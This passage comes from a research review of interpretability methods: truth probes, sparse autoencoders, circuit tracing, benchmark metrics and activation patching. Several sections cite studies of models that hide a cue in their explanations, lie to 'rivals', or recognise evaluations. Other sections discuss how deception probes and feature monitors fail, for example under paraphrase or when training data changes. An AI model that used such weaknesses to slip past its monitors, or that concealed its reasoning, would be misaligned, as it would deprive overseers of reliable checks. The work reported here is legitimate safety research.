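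They ranked the features twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top 200 features in the two rankings had only 22 in common, which is still more than the two or three expected by chance. They then removed different sets of 16 features and measured how many answers changed and how far the probe's reading moved.

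| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive according to gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but changed only half as many of the model's answers. A probe's largest weights are therefore an unreliable guide to what determines the model's answers, partly because they don't reflect how active each feature is.

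Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 percent of the model's answers, so the direction carried something that affected its answers, though the paper's title could suggest that the model didn't use it at all. Removing only the features high in both rankings did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, this changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. These results all come from one layer of one model.

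Tiwari and colleagues left another kind of truth probe out of the main experiment because its 30 most important features changed drastically depending on how strongly they penalized large weights, even though its training accuracy stayed at 98 percent or higher. At one extreme, two of the resulting lists had only 7 percent of their combined features in common. A researcher can't tell from accuracy alone which list to believe.

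*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used a stricter control to test the claim that a model uses a piece of information. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models seldom mentioned the cue when they explained their answers. The experiment tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

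In the strongest case, a fitted direction recovered the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the cue labels and repeated the fitting procedure. The new direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Most of the apparent evidence that the network used the cue therefore did not depend on correct labels, and the comparison with random directions had not revealed this.

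Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests did not establish that the models use the cue, since a model could still use it in a way the tests did not cover. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the interventions being compared differed in size, so that result is hard to interpret.

### When a correlate is enough

A probe whose reading reliably accompanies deception can serve as an alarm, whatever causes the deception, as can the earlier probe for a hidden trigger. Ravichander and colleagues also defend probing as a way to learn what information a representation makes available to a later system. Both uses depend only on what the probe can predict, and neither shows that removing the probe's direction would stop the behaviour.

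*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models whose honesty depended on whether they were dealing with an ally or a rival. A probe trained on both contexts recovered the truth perfectly. The researchers also pushed the activations along the probe's direction in one model that never answered rivals truthfully, but none of 1,000 answers became truthful at any of the four strengths in this test. The pushes were small, at most 8.6 percent of the typical size of an activation, so stronger ones might have worked.

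The same study shows why a monitor's training data matters. A probe trained only on conversations with allies lost its ability to detect the truth in at least one layer. When a model always answers truthfully, a label for what is true is also a label for what the model is about to say, so a probe may learn either. The difference matters only when the model starts to lie, which is when the monitor is needed.

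Probes for whether a model recognizes it is being evaluated have a similar weakness. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one direction had a ranking score of 0.931 on one benchmark, but its median over four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. The best probe's median was only 0.661.

A change in inputs can turn a cue for truth into a cue for falsehood. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on surface features of statements, without a language model's activations, to see how much a truth probe could achieve from those features alone. A classifier trained on "larger than" statements about pairs of numbers got every "smaller than" statement wrong. If a large first number usually makes a "larger than" statement true, it usually makes a "smaller than" statement false. A probe that had learned this cue from "larger than" statements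 would give confident but wrong readings on "smaller than" statements.

Ordinary accuracy may not reveal such failures. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) simulated activations in which a target property and an irrelevant one each had a direction. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.8, changing the irrelevant property by one unit moves the activation 0.8 units along the target's direction. As the overlap grew, standard probes' sensitivity to the irrelevant property rose sharply, by 0.83 to 0.87 on the paper's measure, while their ability to decode the target changed by at most 0.03. The problem was much smaller for one common type of probe on real text where the target was easy to decode.

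Researchers can test whether a probe relies on an irrelevant property by editing that property directly, or by leaving whole kinds of input out of the probe's training data. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) uses logical proofs with 30 different structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, and tests each probe on a structure it was not trained on. A probe that has only memorized familiar structures should fail this test, even if it would pass one on new examples of those structures.

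## When does a dictionary or simplified copy show its own structure and not the network's?

Like probes, sparse autoencoders and simplified copies are surrogate models. Researchers can check a probe against the labels it was trained on. Sparse autoencoders are appealing largely because they need no labels, but this also means their training provides no correct answers to check them against.

### What the training objective rewards

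In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assumed that each activation is a sum of a few unknown directions, which they called the network's features. They wanted a dictionary with an entry close to each of these directions. A sparse autoencoder's encoder, W_in, turns an activation h into a sparse code z, and its decoder, W_out, rebuilds the activation as ĥ. The encoder and decoder each hold one vector per dictionary entry.

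Training adjusts both to minimize the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the amounts in the code, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to reconstruction error. Training usually keeps every entry at a length of one. Otherwise the autoencoder could double the length of every entry and halve every amount, which would halve the penalty without improving the reconstruction. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest amounts.

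This formula includes neither the network's own directions nor anything that later layers do with h. Training therefore favours whichever dictionary reconstructs the activations closely with the smallest penalty. Cunningham and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which this procedure recovers the directions that generated the data, but it can fail when a different dictionary has a smaller penalty.

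### Features with holes in them

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that a sparser description is available whenever one concept implies another. Suppose a network has a direction s for "starts with S" and a perpendicular direction t for the word "short". The activation for "sand" contains only s, but the one for "short" is s + t. The table compares a dictionary with the entries s and t to one with the entries s and s + t.

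| Word | Activation | Amounts of s and t | Total | Amounts of s and s + t | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | s | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | s + t | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct "sand" and "short" perfectly, and the second uses fewer active features. Its first feature is active on "sand" and other words beginning with S, so a researcher would label it "starts with S". But it is inactive on "short", because the feature for "short" has absorbed the direction for the initial S.

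Chanin and colleagues prove that even partial absorption lowers the penalty. If the second entry is t + δs, with δ between 0 and 1, reconstruction stays perfect and the average penalty is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

p₁₁ is the share of inputs that contain both directions, and p₁₀ is the share that contain only s. In one of the paper's simulations, these shares are 5 and 20 percent, and full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. In the proof, the second entry can grow longer than one, which training normally forbids. If its length stays at one, the penalty for "short" is 1.41 instead of 1, but absorption still lowers it from 2.

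A real case appears in a public autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. It was only about a fifth as aligned with a probe's "starts with S" direction as feature 6510, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting feature 1085 to zero strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect once the probe's direction had been removed from the feature. The model therefore had the first-letter information for "short" and used it, even though the dictionary's apparent S detector did not show it.

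Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They measured it only for first letters, where the right answer is always known, so the rate for a concept like deception could be quite different. But deception also includes narrower concepts, such as flattery or fraud, and a deception feature that failed to activate on some of them would be a poor detector.

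### Features that split and combine

Researchers choose a dictionary's size before training, and the choice affects which concepts the network seems to have. In one early example, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had separate features for the letters, the digits and encoded text. This splitting doesn't have to mislead anyone, because all three features are still easy to recognize.

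*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) showed that larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six entries needs two of them, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine can have an entry for each combination and needs only one. The sparsity penalty favours using one entry, even though the network in this example has no single unit for "blue square".

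Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in GPT-2 Small by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 entries of a first one. The second autoencoder broke an entry for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model shown only descriptions of an entry's parts picked the right entry out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

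The second autoencoder has the same kind of objective as the first, so we have no more reason to think its parts are the network's own. It also explained only 55 percent of the variation among the entries. The experiment is good evidence that many features in a large dictionary can be divided further, but it doesn't identify the units GPT-2 computes with.

Small dictionaries miss features that larger ones find, so choosing a small one does not solve the problem. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes on the task at hand.

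A larger dictionary can also make features less useful to people. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in image models, features from larger dictionaries could be worse at tracking deliberate changes to attributes that human annotators had labelled.

### Different features from the same data

Even when its size is fixed, a dictionary depends on the random numbers that training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, with different random seeds. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder vectors and between their decoder vectors.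 Only 30 percent of features were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent for the much smaller Pythia 160M.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its counterpart in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to fragments of words. A researcher with only the first dictionary would have had no reason to doubt the feature.

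*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that training was robust across two seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies like this one used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty-based design, which they also found more stable than TopK.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this difference on GPT-2, with 96 seeds in the main experiment. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 percent.

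| Type of autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The TopK dictionary with 64 active features fits the activations best but is the least reproducible. More training lowered the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8 percent. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a much sharper drop in stability when more features could be active at once, from about 64 percent stable at k = 64 to almost none at k = 256.

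An unstable feature can still reflect real structure in the network. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space, but their individual directions differ. If a network uses a plane, one run may produce one set of directions for it and another run a rotated set. They reproduced this in artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A researcher can then trust that the plane is real, but not the labels on its individual directions.

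It is easy to overestimate stability when the training runs share an initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one random seed for every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection. The shared seed probably helped another team match features between layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of archetypal autoencoders, one proposed remedy, to shared initialization.

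*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a method cannot be recovering the true concepts if its results change from run to run. But consistent results don't show that it has recovered them. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so independent runs can produce "starts with S" features that all miss the same words.

### Readings that change with one word

A single trained dictionary can also give very different sets of active features for similar sentences. Li and colleagues searched for the one token whose replacement or addition most changes which features are active. They adapted their search method from other researchers' work on getting language models to produce harmful text. In Gemma-2-9B, the altered prompts kept only about 20 to 30 percent of the original active features. A different attack nearly doubled the overlap with the features of an unrelated sentence.

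To check whether the language model itself had changed, the team trained probes for broad properties, such as whether a prompt was harmful. The share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points on the altered prompts. This is good evidence that the activations still encoded the broad topic, but weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because a new word often brings new content, which the dictionary may have represented correctly.

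Their test with synonyms avoids most of this difficulty. Another language model replaced one word in each prompt with a synonym, and the overlap in active features fell to between 66 and 73 percent. But these replacements never switched off the individual features the team had selected for being most active. An ordinary change of wording therefore disturbs the full set of active features more than the strongest ones. Li and colleagues say their results are not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and suggest using attacks like theirs to filter out unreliable features.

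In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced part of the fragility to the cutoff in TopK autoencoders, which keeps only the k highest-scoring features. Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. If a paraphrase lowers the second score to 2.99, the third feature replaces the second in the code, although the activation has barely changed.

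In GPT-2, features closest to the cutoff dropped out under paraphrase 94.1 percent of the time, versus 0.6 percent for those farthest from it. Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced reconstruction error but also lowered a rare feature's chance of surviving a paraphrase from 0.645 to 0.497. Common features were much more stable. Huang and colleagues then added a training term that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors, which raised the survival of rare features by 8.83 percentage points.

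### Simplified copies on unfamiliar data

Other surrogates keep the network's own parts but discard some detail. Friedman and colleagues tested such copies of small transformers that had learned to close brackets in sequences like "([]{})". The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep.

The researchers simplified one attention head in the second layer. An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and takes most of its information from the positions that match best. They made three kinds of copy:

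- **Fewer dimensions.** They found the directions along which the keys and queries varied most in 1,000 training sequences, and removed the rest.
- **Clusters.** They sorted the same keys and queries into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of its nearest group.
- **One position only.** They left the keys and queries alone but made the head attend solely to the best match.

With only four dimensions, the copy matched nearly 100 percent of the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy's predictions often differed. At nesting depths of 11 and 12, just beyond the training data, an eight-dimensional copy failed in cases where the original succeeded. The simplified vectors seem to have kept whether the depth was odd or even, which was usually enough for familiar sequences, but lost finer information about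 the depth.

The third kind of copy erred in the other direction. It matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

Friedman and colleagues then trained somewhat larger models to predict the next character in Java code. Copies with fewer dimensions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The gap was largest when the team simplified a head that helps to repeat words from earlier in the code. The copy then agreed with the original on 75 percent of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61 percent in one of the other languages. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, and the team found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting.

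Discarding the directions with the least variation is risky because a small signal can still determine the output. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. With only the two most variable directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one. Someone looking at a two-dimensional plot of this network could easily conclude that it had never learned the hard feature.

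### Replacement models and their error terms

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) combined dictionary learning with a simplified copy by replacing the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing a single activation. In the cross-layer version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of several later layers. The resulting replacement model uses sparse features in place of the MLP neurons.

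An attribution graph shows how the replacement model handles one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the possible next tokens, and its links give the direct effect of one node on another. The researchers keep these effects simple by fixing the attention patterns at their values from the original model's run.

The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the graph also needs error nodes. Suppose an MLP layer outputs (6, 4) and the transcoder predicts (5, 1). The error node holds the difference, (1, 3), and adding it back gives exactly (6, 4). The corrected replacement model reproduces the original output on that prompt however poor the transcoder is, so the agreement is no evidence that the features are right. Without such corrections, the largest replacement model chose the same top token as the original 50 percent of the time, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit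 Tracing*, a set of reading notes on the work.

An error node can affect later features, but it has no description and the graph does not trace its causes. If an error node contains an important step, the explanation stops there. The graph also holds attention patterns fixed. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", it might show that information from "Tower" makes "Paris" more likely, but it can't show why the model attended to "Tower". Transcoders also have a sparsity penalty, so their features can absorb or combine concepts.

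For these reasons, it is better to treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. With the open-source library *circuit-tracer*, researchers can set a feature to a chosen value and check whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Does a surrogate have to be unique or exact?

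Paulo and Belrose still recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues take a similar position. On this view, two dictionaries can both be good, much as two sets of coordinates can both describe the same landscape. Other researchers prefer to avoid choosing between dictionaries by studying neurons directly.

Some of the recent evidence supports the pragmatic view. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random sets of stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The features that vary most between runs therefore tend to matter least individually. New dictionaries they built from features that recurred across runs were more stable, with almost no loss in reconstruction. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations. Dictionaries from different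 seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but the causally important features were similarly concentrated across separately trained networks, by the paper's measure.

Paraphrasing a text can switch off a dictionary's features, which is a problem for monitoring because a monitoring system has to work on whatever wording a user chooses. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, paraphrases most often switched off rare features, which are the main reason to build larger dictionaries. The researchers' repair made these features more reliable, but many still switched off.

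How much uniqueness matters also depends on the claim. If a researcher says that strengthening a feature makes a model more polite, they can test this on the model, and it doesn't matter whether another dictionary contains the same feature. Uniqueness matters more when a researcher claims to have listed everything a model represents. Some researchers have hoped for such a list because it might let them verify, for example, that a model will never lie. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for the same layer of Pythia 160M, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

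## What can a good score fail to show?

Researchers compare dictionaries using metrics such as how closely a dictionary reconstructs activations, how well a language model can describe its features, and how useful the features are in practical tasks. Circuit researchers also rely on scores, such as how much of a model's behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces.

A high score is misleading if the metric gives high scores for something that also occurs when the claim is false. Scores can also depend on seemingly technical choices, so that another reasonable choice would have supported a different conclusion.

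### How automatic scoring works

A dictionary can have more than 100,000 features, which is far too many for people to label. Researchers therefore use language models to write the labels and to grade them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a typical procedure:

1. They picked 200 features at random, leaving out any that were almost never active.
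2. For each feature, they collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most.
3. A language model read these passages and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions".
4. The researchers assembled 100 test passages. Half activated the feature at varying strengths, and half did not activate it at all.
5. A second language model read the description and predicted which test passages would activate the feature.
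6. The feature's score was the share of correct predictions, so guessing would give about 0.5.

Another version, called fuzzing, marks some words in each passage, and the language model judges whether those words are the ones that activate the feature.

Both versions measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active. A high average score does not necessarily mean that the dictionary has found concepts the network learned, though researchers have often treated it as a sign of this. A feature that responds only to the word "papers" is very easy to describe, and a network can have one without learning anything.

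### Similar scores for trained and random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on four altered versions of each model.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | They used the model's weights from before training |
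| Re-randomized, including embeddings | They replaced all weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back |
| Control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared |

The control is the only version in which a word has no consistent vector. The team expected its features to be impossible to describe.

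In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the random networks did worse than the trained one, and this gap narrowed as the models grew. An earlier study found that automatic scores easily distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, so success on a small model is not a good reason to trust the metric on a large one.

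Features from the random networks show how this can happen. One feature in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, student essays or vehicle documents. Another, in a fully re-randomized network, was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company Stark Raving Solutions. The language model described the second feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

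As with probes, this happens partly because random layers still give each word a recognizable vector. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already resembles the data sparse autoencoders are designed for, because any passage contains only a few of the many possible words, and that random layers preserve this structure. In small experiments, random layers also seemed to make their inputs sparser. The team did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

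The trained and random networks did differ in how many tokens each feature responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if all of a feature's activation falls on one token and 2 bits if it is split equally among four, such as "doctor", "nurse", "clinic" and "ward". In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, but the random networks' features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, because the control's features had high entropy too. But in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, some of the trained network's features had both high entropy and accurate descriptions, as one would expect of an abstract concept.

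Dictionaries for trained networks may still contain nontrivial features despite these results. But "the word 'papers'" may be a perfectly accurate description of a feature in a random network, so it is a mistake to conclude from a high average score that training produced the features.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model as it was and randomized part of the dictionary instead. They trained three restricted versions, with random values either in the decoder, which holds the features' directions, or in the encoder, which determines when features are active:

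- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns as usual.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts out random and can move only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

Besides reconstruction and automatic interpretability, they used two practical tests. Sparse probing picks the feature that best separates texts with and without some property, then measures how well a classifier does using only that feature. Causal editing tests whether researchers can change one fact without disturbing others. For example, they might copy some feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.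 A separate training step chooses which features to copy.

The table shows the results for one common type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

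According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained dictionaries in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures use the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline did this well on all three. The frozen decoder came close in probing but was much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two models and three layers, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. "Match" is therefore too strong, but the gaps are small given how severely the baselines are restricted.

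The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the team raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 to the learned direction, the decoder kept most of its performance, scoring 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing.

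An autoencoder with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, and some metrics depend only on the encoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested this by shuffling the decoder of a public autoencoder, so that each feature was active on the same text but had another feature's direction. The automatic interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and two versions of sparse probing barely changed, while the causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A good interpretability score is therefore no evidence that a feature has the right direction, which researchers rely on when they steer a model.

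This makes the frozen decoder's good probing score much less surprising. The frozen encoder is a harder test for metrics that depend on when features are active, and it did worse on them, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. Chanin also tested a dictionary with a random encoder and decoder, which scored 0.69 for interpretability against 0.79 for the original. These metrics can therefore detect a completely random dictionary, but it still scores far better than guessing.

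### Data with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries on artificial data, where they knew the correct answer. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders the right settings, with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features.

When every direction was equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of the three found 3 of the 3,200 directions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent, so the task was possible.

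In a more realistic version, some directions were far more common than others. All four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. A dictionary can greatly reduce its reconstruction error by representing common features well, even if it misses most rare ones.

The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where versions with random parts again came close to the fully trained one. The experiment shows that explained variance is a poor way to estimate what share of a real model's features a dictionary finds, but it does not measure that share.

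### An audit of the benchmarks

Many researchers compare autoencoders with SAEBench, a standard collection of metrics. Chanin audited six of them with three tests.

A good score may not be repeatable. Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. The sparse probing and automatic interpretability scores varied by around 1 percent or less, but one version of the Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) metric varied by 23 percent.

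A useful score should generally improve as an autoencoder trains, and it should distinguish good autoencoders from worse ones. Chanin tracked four very different autoencoders through training, then four similar ones with three seeds each.

**Agreement with known features.** Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, then checked whether the higher-scoring autoencoders had recovered those features better. A perfect dictionary, built directly from the known features, served as a reference.

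TPP and another metric, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), failed more than one of these tests. For TPP, researchers train probes for several categories, such as professions, and remove the features that matter most to one probe. A high score means that this probe loses more accuracy than the others. For SCR, they train a probe on biased data, such as a dataset in which all the doctors are men, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they remove the features associated with gender.

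When Chanin removed 500 features at a time, the TPP and SCR scores both fell during training, as if the autoencoders were getting worse. At its standard setting of 10 features, TPP had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely a dictionary's directions matched the known ones. SCR did correlate with this at the same setting (0.65), but it ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to get lower scores.

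The most reliable metric was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and chooses the probe's settings more carefully, but it still distinguished poorly between similar autoencoders. On several other metrics, each of the three training seeds gave a different winner among the four similar designs. A researcher who trained each design once could easily report an improvement that came from the seed.

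A metric can be repeatable without being valid. The sae-probes score stayed the same to three decimal places after Chanin shuffled the decoder. Automatic interpretability was also highly repeatable, but Chanin couldn't test it against known features because those features were artificial and had no meaning that words could describe.

### Metrics that detect an untrained dictionary

Klotz and colleagues show that some metrics can do better. Working with image models, they started from attributes that people had labelled, such as the pattern on a bird's belly, instead of asking a language model to describe whatever a feature responded to.

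To compute MATCHScore, the researchers search for up to three features that together are active on the images with a given attribute and inactive on the rest. A larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match, so the score rises with dictionary size even without training. The researchers therefore subtract the untrained dictionary's score when comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

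Their second metric, TAPAScore, uses pairs of images that differ in only one attribute, such as a bird's belly edited from solid to striped. After that edit, the features matched to "striped" should switch on, and those matched to "solid" should switch off. If "striped" switches on in a net 40 percent of pairs and "solid" switches off in a net 30 percent, the score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

Both metrics clearly fell when the researchers replaced trained dictionaries with an untrained one or with random activations, and TAPAScore dropped almost to zero. Of three existing metrics, one hardly changed, another did not separate the conditions on bird photographs, and the third scored the untrained dictionary higher than the trained ones.

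TAPAScore is harder to pass by accident because the researchers choose the attribute in advance and then change it in the image. A feature that happens to be active on many striped birds, perhaps because of their usual background, shouldn't respond when only the stripes change. The test requires labelled attributes and carefully edited images, which would be difficult to produce for a concept like deception. The untrained dictionary was also an easier baseline to beat than the partly trained ones in Korznikov and colleagues' study, and Klotz and colleagues did not test those. A good TAPAScore shows that a feature tracks an attribute of the image, which can be true even if the network never uses the feature.

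### Two scores that rank components differently

Researchers who look for circuits often patch one component at a time and keep those with the largest effects, but the ranking depends on how they measure an effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two common measures, the probability of the right answer and the logit difference between the right and wrong answers.

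Logits are the model's raw scores for each possible next token. To get a token's probability, the model raises e to the power of its logit and divides by the total for all tokens. In an invented example, a model can answer only "Paris", "Rome" or "the". On the Colosseum sentence, their logits are 1, 3 and 3, so the probability of "Paris" is

e¹ / (e¹ + e³ + e³) = 0.063

On the Eiffel Tower sentence, the logits for the two cities are swapped, so the logit difference is −2 in one run and +2 in the other. The researcher patches two components from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. Component A raises the logits of both cities by 2, and component B lowers the logit of "Rome" by 1.

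| Patch | Logits for "Paris", "Rome", "the" | Probability of "Paris" | Gain in probability | Logit difference | Share of difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 3 | 0.063 | n/a | −2 | n/a |
| Component A | 3, 5, 3 | 0.107 | 0.043 | −2 | 0 |
| Component B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.090 | 0.027 | −1 | 0.25 |

Probability ranks A first, while logit difference ranks B first and scores A at zero. Zhang and Nanda generally prefer logit difference because it cancels out the effect of components that raise the logits of every candidate answer equally. That makes sense for a claim about how the model chooses between Paris and Rome, but a researcher who wants to know why the model answers with a city at all would need to find A.

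Researchers who measure probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because probability can't fall below zero. GPT-2 Small has two attention heads that lower the score of the right name in sentences about John and Mary. In one experiment, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. The researchers counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a head that lowered the probability meant an effect of −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and missed the cutoff, although the researchers detected it using logit difference.

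Even logit difference does not show whether the model's answer changes, which is why the two sides of the subspace patching dispute could interpret the same result differently.

### How researchers corrupt the input

Researchers can remove the relevant information in a patching experiment by swapping "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", as in the earlier examples, or by adding random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower".

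The paper that introduced the fact-editing method ROME used noise when it proposed that language models recall facts mainly in their early-to-middle MLP layers. When Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL, the effect of patching peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared when they swapped the landmarks instead. Patching several neighbouring layers together, as the original study did, also exaggerated the peak. With five layers at a time, it was 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

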